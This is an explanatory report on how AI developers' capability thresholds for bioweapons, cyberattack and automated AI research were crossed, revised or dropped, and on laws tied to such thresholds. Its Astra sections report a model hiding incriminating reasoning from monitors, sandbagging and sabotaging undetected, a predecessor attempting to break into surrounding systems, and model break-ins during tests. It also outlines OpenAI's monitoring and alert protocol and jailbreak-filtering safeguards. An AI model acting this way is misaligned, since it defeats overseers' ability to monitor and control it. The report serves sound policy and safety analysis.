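OpenAI's first High rating for cyberattack capability also began as a precaution. When the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an entire attack.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cyberattack. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

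Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the weakest part of the evidence because the test's answers may have leaked. OpenAI also used a newer version of the test, which targets the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It found that Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Astra also discovered two flaws and used them in an attack that it could not have memorised, because nobody had known about the flaws.

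The expert tests came closest to the wording of the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer itself. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI ran or commissioned these tests, but the evidence is still much more direct than anything available for biology, because a tester can let a model carry out a real attack on an isolated computer.

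OpenAI reported Astra's scores under the wider access it gives to vetted defenders. These scores measure what the model can do, and so whether it crosses a capability threshold, but not what an ordinary user can get from it.

Other companies' models may have similar cyber capabilities without being counted as crossing a threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although it calls Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 its strongest models in this area. Mythos 5.1 might well qualify as High under OpenAI's definition. Gemini 3 Pro triggered Google's cyber alert in tests in November 2025, but Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. A count of declared crossings would therefore show OpenAI far ahead, even though much of the difference could come from how the companies define their thresholds.

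### Automated AI research: a verdict with shrinking confidence

Anthropic has continued to judge that its models are below its threshold for automated AI research, but has found this harder to defend. In February 2026, when the threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April, it was less confident in its conclusion for Claude Mythos Preview than for any earlier model, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that section of the model's system card.

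One reason is that the tests have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in METR's tests of publicly available models. The problem also extends beyond tests of research ability. In September, Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and the model was manipulating simulated people.

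For its August report Anthropic used a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying cause of technical problems that the company's own staff had solved. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85. Model 2 is about 22 points short of that, but it closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and 85 per cent, even though Anthropic describes it as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

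The other half of the current threshold is met if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. This is harder to test because it requires measuring progress across the whole company and estimating what would have happened there without AI. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It rated the overall risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before.

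In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR saw much more confidential material for the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

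Those two conclusions are compatible. The danger Anthropic has in mind is research that keeps speeding itself up until models gain as much in a year as they would from a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. A doubling of the pace is meant as an early warning, so a company could pass that threshold while the danger is still some way off.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The central estimate is practically at the threshold, and the range extends well above and below it.

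The choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed. In early 2026 Anthropic defined its doubling relative to progress from 2018 to 2024, and its August report refers to the pace before AI began to speed up research. METR's baseline runs to October 2025. If AI tools were already helping researchers by then, METR's comparison understates the acceleration that Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect.

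Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret the evidence they could see.

Four days after METR published, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its next models, and the company again judged that they had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment on biology but rejects this one because it came so soon after METR's estimate. METR's range does not prove that the threshold was crossed. But Anthropic treated its early models as past the biological threshold when it could not rule that out, and by the same standard it would struggle to justify placing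 Mythos 5.2 below this one.

OpenAI judged in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High level for automated research, and Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level. Both models are much weaker than Astra or Mythos 5.2.

### Smaller models and companies without a comparable threshold

Smaller models have crossed these thresholds much less consistently. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, with its ordinary safeguards because the company could still rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, to be as harmful as possible in biology and cyberattack, and judged that even this copy fell short of its High threshold. Neither was a frontier model when it came out, so they are not evidence against the claim that all frontier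 models cross the thresholds, but they show that the tests could still place a model below a threshold in 2025.

Some developers' thresholds do not allow this comparison. In its 2025 framework, xAI limited how often a model may comply with dangerous requests, regardless of what the model could do if it complied. Grok 4 could meet such a limit by refusing, even if it knew enough to be rated High under OpenAI's definition. In its own 2025 framework, Meta considered safeguards as well as ability, and barred the release of a model at its High level until safeguards had reduced the risk. By releasing the weights of Llama 4, Meta implied that the model was below that level.

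METR's 2025 survey of twelve companies' policies did not include the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, that year. It could not rule out that most of the models had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks, though it found none above its higher "red line". It found none above even the warning level for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

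Nearly all frontier models have therefore crossed only one threshold, the one for helping people with modest skills make known biological weapons. This is best documented at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's 2025 models reached an alert level just below its equivalent threshold. OpenAI has established that its highest level for cyberattack capability has been crossed, while Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold. Anthropic still places its newest models below its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, but only the judgment about novel weapons has held up well under outside criticism.

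## What did developers do when their models crossed?

When tests could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make known biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI added the safeguards they had promised. But they reworded or dropped some other thresholds, and made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. They often made these changes before any model had clearly crossed the threshold in question. A company may make such a change because it has learned something about the danger, or because the old rule has become too hard to keep.

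### A safeguard that became standard

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that crossed the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to run under ASL-3.

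ASL-3 requires safeguards against both misuse and theft. For misuse, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Its main tool is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. People try to get past these filters with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. In response, Anthropic attacks its own system, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and watches for new ones so it can fix them quickly. It exempts some vetted users from the filters. A developer that published its model's weights could probably not meet the misuse standard.

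Anthropic aimed to protect its models' weights from theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees, but not by state hackers who specifically target the company. It expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff to work on this.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is plausible, although a single stolen copy posted online would also give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic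 cited no new evidence about insiders, and the timing suggests that it also wanted a standard it could meet.

In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic has not given a total cost for its ASL-3 measures, but it said in February 2026 that it had managed them all alone and "at reasonable costs".

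Anthropic has since promised to keep ASL-3 or stronger protections for models past this threshold, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. It says that its policy pushed it to develop them and that some other companies have built similar classifiers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company also prepared stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. Both companies acted on new evidence, though only evidence that their tests were no longer reassuring. The if-then commitment worked much as its designers had intended, partly because the safeguards were affordable.

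### Thresholds reworded or demoted

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. A model that reached it would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. By May 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached it.

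Anthropic said it had adopted the original threshold provisionally, while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the ability did not warrant ASL-3 at the level first considered. It published no test results with this explanation. Compliance may also have been a reason for the change, because ASL-3 was not in place until seven months later, and Anthropic would have had to stop work on any model that crossed the old threshold before then.

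In April 2025, OpenAI also removed its threshold for autonomous replication and moved the danger to a list of research topics. Under its 2023 framework, a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction was at the Critical level, and OpenAI could not develop it further without safeguards that lowered the risk. OpenAI said that it did not yet understand the threat well enough to track it formally, which is a reason to study the danger but not evidence that it is smaller.

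Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, and both are now harder to cross.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers | Replaces the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to a new weapon |
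| Automated research, lower threshold | Does all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | None |
| Automated research, upper threshold | Fits two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further |

Under the 2025 wording of the weapons threshold, speeding up the work counted, so someone could have argued that the time Mythos 5.2 saved in Anthropic's exercise was enough to cross it. It isn't enough under the current wording, because the participants still needed an expert's judgement. The comparison is imperfect because the old threshold was about state programmes, and the exercise didn't test those. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold again in May.

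The only reason Anthropic gave for the May revision was to track the threat more closely. The revised version may well do so, because speeding up a team's work might not help it succeed if it lacks a crucial specialist. But Anthropic cited no new finding about how people make weapons, and outsiders can't tell how Mythos 5, released in June, would have fared under the earlier version.

Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automated research while it was struggling to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it. Under the old policy, a model past this threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model would not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. The second requirement partly survives in the current policy, which has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic now discusses that danger in the risk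 reports it publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic revised the remaining threshold in April 2026 to match what it had originally meant, and again in July to exclude the case where the overall pace of progress stays level. The difficulty was in deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold, rather than in providing the safeguards.

This wording also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether this rule applies. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, has also been able to request such a review. Anthropic has done more than the rule required by inviting METR to review its reports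 without having declared the threshold crossed.

### A category dropped

OpenAI's first framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI (2023) defined medium as about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high model would be as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country. A critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI warned that it could be used to control nations and interfere with democracy.

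OpenAI rated GPT-4o, and later o1, medium risk for persuasion in 2024. The rating had no practical consequences, because the framework allowed the company to release any model whose risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework itself, OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

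Mowshowitz rejected that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that society might be able to cope with a flood of mediocre propaganda but not with a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. He added that a company needs to track a danger long before it becomes a problem, because that is the purpose of a preparedness framework.

This objection seems sound for the two upper levels. OpenAI did not report that persuasion had turned out to be less dangerous than it thought in 2023. A model that could control governments could also plausibly do damage on the scale of the new definition, though the harm might build up too slowly or be too hard to measure to meet OpenAI's other conditions. The difficulty of complying does not explain the change well either, because OpenAI did not have to do anything when a model was rated medium. But the change did mean that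 OpenAI would not have to hold back a future model that reached the high level.

The same revision removed the low and medium levels in every area. OpenAI said these levels had played no part in its actual work, which was true of release decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* still defends them, even though every decent model was by then at least medium. When a model moved from low to medium, the public learned that it was one step away from a level with consequences. Now a model is either rated High or not rated at all, so outsiders learn less about how close it is to High.

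### Anthropic splits its commitment

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them at once, the company had to find a temporary substitute that protected equally well. If it could not find one that protected against misuse, it had to withdraw the model from users, and if it could not find one that protected against theft, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause training any equally or more capable model until its security was good enough.

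In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do whatever other companies do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list if other companies don't.

| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make a known weapon | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
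| Replace the specialists needed for a new weapon | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make the same case for well-funded teams with expert staff, which probably requires security near level SL4 |
| Automate AI research or double its pace | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour, and publish a reviewed risk report | Make a strong case that neither leading states nor the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use the model for a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

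SL4 is a level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. It is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop even their highest-priority operations.

Anthropic's plans for its own models and its recommendations are nearly the same for known weapons, and it expects to meet the stricter of the two, though it doesn't guarantee this. The two differ more for more capable models. In 2025 Anthropic expected a model past its second biological threshold to need ASL-4, a tougher set of safeguards that it had not yet written. For such a model, it now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 more widely, and it has moved the requirement for better security into its recommendations.

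Anthropic gave three reasons for the split. Its tests had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

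Anthropic also worried that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

By its own account, Anthropic ended the commitment mainly because it expected compliance to become too difficult, although compliance had been manageable so far. Inconclusive test results played a smaller part, and they are no reason to think that the danger has shrunk.

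The old commitment was also less absolute than Anthropic now suggests when it describes it as binding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Competitors' behaviour, which the old policy treated as an exception, now largely determines whether Anthropic promises to wait.

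The new policy makes two promises to delay. First, if Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it does. If only one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

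If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models past the automated-research threshold and one of Anthropic's two rivals protected its model badly, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. This is close to the situation that Anthropic feared when it changed the policy, and it may be the most likely one. Both promises cover only the automated-research threshold, so Anthropic no longer explicitly promises to delay when a model crosses a biological threshold. It says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and an April 2026 revision confirmed that it may.

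In exchange, Anthropic must now explain more about its decisions. It must say when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk (the total danger left after safeguards), even if their marginal risk is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If competitors' actions are a major reason for going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

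A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework is more like Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that capability area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

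The last condition, which OpenAI presents as a protection against a race to the bottom, is a weak one. If the worst developer stopped 20 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 30 per cent. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained the release of Astra.

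### Astra reaches the top level

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks.

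On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the company's first pause in development in response to safety concerns.

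The threshold was only one cause of the two-week pause, and perhaps not the main one. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that it had used the time to make its training systems more secure. It had also stopped some work immediately after the break-in, weeks before it had doubts about Astra. Yet it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI would probably have paused something even without the threshold. The threshold's clearest effect was that Astra came under the strictest controls before anyone had established that it was Critical.

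Under those controls, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm is false, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays".

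OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Anthropic, which had also reported break-ins by its models, told Axios that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause.

### What users of Astra got

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to add defenders in its Daybreak Blue access programme. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse forbidden requests and added filters. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters might have caught some of the rest.

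OpenAI also needed to show that Astra would not attack other systems on its own initiative. It gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried those routes in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that testers had told the model to evade its monitors. But the company relies on monitors that read the model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, so the weakness affects one of its main safeguards.

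### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

OpenAI's two frameworks set different conditions for a model like Astra.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber capability | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Exploits them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Judged that Astra met the 2025 definition |
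| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to high or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some training and other work, and continued the rest under stricter controls |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Released the model with limits on advanced cyber use |

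The 2025 revision made OpenAI's framework stricter in one respect, by making the top level easier to reach. Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which is far from every software project. Under the 2023 definitions, it might have been rated only high, a level that already included valuable exploits against hardened targets.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also made the condition for release vaguer. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its safeguards, and to release it only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower. Astra might have passed, since the 2023 framework accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. But OpenAI would have had to publish a rating that outsiders could compare with the definition. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership decides what "sufficiently" means. The review *OpenAI rewrote its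 Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little, because they don't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the instruction took effect. If it applied only once Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI complied, because by 1 September it had new safeguards in place and had judged them sufficient. But the framework allows OpenAI to treat a model as past a threshold when it cannot rule that out, and by 6 August OpenAI could not rule it out for Astra. On a strict reading, it should then have stopped all development until it had specified a Critical standard, but it stopped only part. The partial pause still achieved much of the halt's purpose, because the work that continued had to meet the new controls. OpenAI has published a description of Astra's safeguards but no general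 standard for checking the next model.

### A rewrite still unfinished

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On 28 May 2026, it still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It announced the rewrite on 18 August, after the first warning about Astra.

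Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching levels it had only imagined when it wrote the framework. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach covering all of training. The day before, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

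OpenAI rewrote its framework partly in response to new evidence. It had not rated any model Critical before Astra, and Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Models below the top threshold had therefore done real damage during a test, before any release. OpenAI also admitted that until then it had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. The old framework had also become difficult to apply, because it required OpenAI to halt until it had specified a Critical standard but gave no indication of what that standard should contain.

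OpenAI has since published new rules in pieces rather than a finished successor to the 2025 framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those required in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Between 20 September and 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

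OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current practices. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These checks depend on a model's stage of development, so they apply whether or not it has crossed a new capability threshold.

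## What do laws attach to crossing a threshold?

At first, a developer that ignored its own capability threshold broke only a promise. The EU and three American states have since passed laws that attach duties to thresholds. Some are compute thresholds, which lawmakers set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others are capability thresholds, which developers must have but can largely set themselves.

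### Counting operations

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each of its weights, or parameters, and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, that gives:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test.

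The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless that argument is accepted, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. If every frontier model is above the threshold, these duties apply by default to every provider of one.

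The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Both figures rely on outside estimates, because few developers publish how much computing power they use.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the figure outdated. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

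A California state department must recommend changes to the definition each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would also let only Congress change its threshold of 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### When the frontier passes underneath

A capable model can also fall below a compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

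Some models at the frontier have fallen below California's higher threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high, which is a reason to treat counts like Epoch AI's with caution. Anthropic treats its leading models as past its threshold for known biological weapons, so some of them were probably past that threshold without being "frontier models" under Californian law.

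Training methods keep improving, so the same ability takes less computation to produce each year. Suppose they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of doubled progress. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce this year will take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, which is below even the EU's threshold. If a developer instead triples its computing power each year, the successor to a model trained with 10^25 operations today will use more than 10^26 in three years.

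If developers keep using efficiency gains to train larger models, every leading model ends up above a fixed threshold. They can also use those gains to train cheaper models of equal ability, in which case dangerous models can fall below it. A company may do both, selling a large model and a small one that is nearly as capable.

Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer users, which is large for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. California counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning as training compute, but not what a finished model uses to reason.

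Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the size of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold at a tenth of that size would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Like CDC's reference value for lead, such a threshold would keep the number above it fairly steady, but it would still miss an unusually efficient model.

A bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because the definition doesn't depend on a count of operations, a more efficient training method would not take a model outside it. But somebody would have to decide what counts as performing well, and companies have the same difficulty with their own capability thresholds.

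### California and New York: a promise becomes a duty

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has required developers to publish a report with each new model trained using more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

This framework must include thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), explains that the company sets these thresholds and evaluates its own models against them. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify how capable a model may be before that becomes too likely. One company could set its threshold at helping a biology student and another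 at helping a professional virologist, and both could comply.

If every frontier model crossed its developer's thresholds, SB 53 would add nothing to what the developers had already promised. It does make those promises enforceable, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company required to have a framework. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one.

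New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that the act also covers companies with revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Illinois, the third state, will add yearly independent audits in 2028, which should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework unnoticed.

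It can be unclear which document the law makes binding. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one California requires, and uses the older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's best-known commitment, to halt development at the Critical level, is in the older document, so the duty to comply under California law may not cover it.

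### The EU Code: tiers fixed in advance

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies another way. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so for most companies the compute threshold determines whether they need the capability thresholds.

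Signatories must define tiers for each of four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. The company must explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for uncertainty. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. Before a model goes on sale, the company must also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

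Companies still choose how much risk to accept, but they must choose beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement critical because it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Loose definitions weaken this protection. OpenAI's wording, "meaningful" help for novices, leaves much of the decision open until the test results are in.

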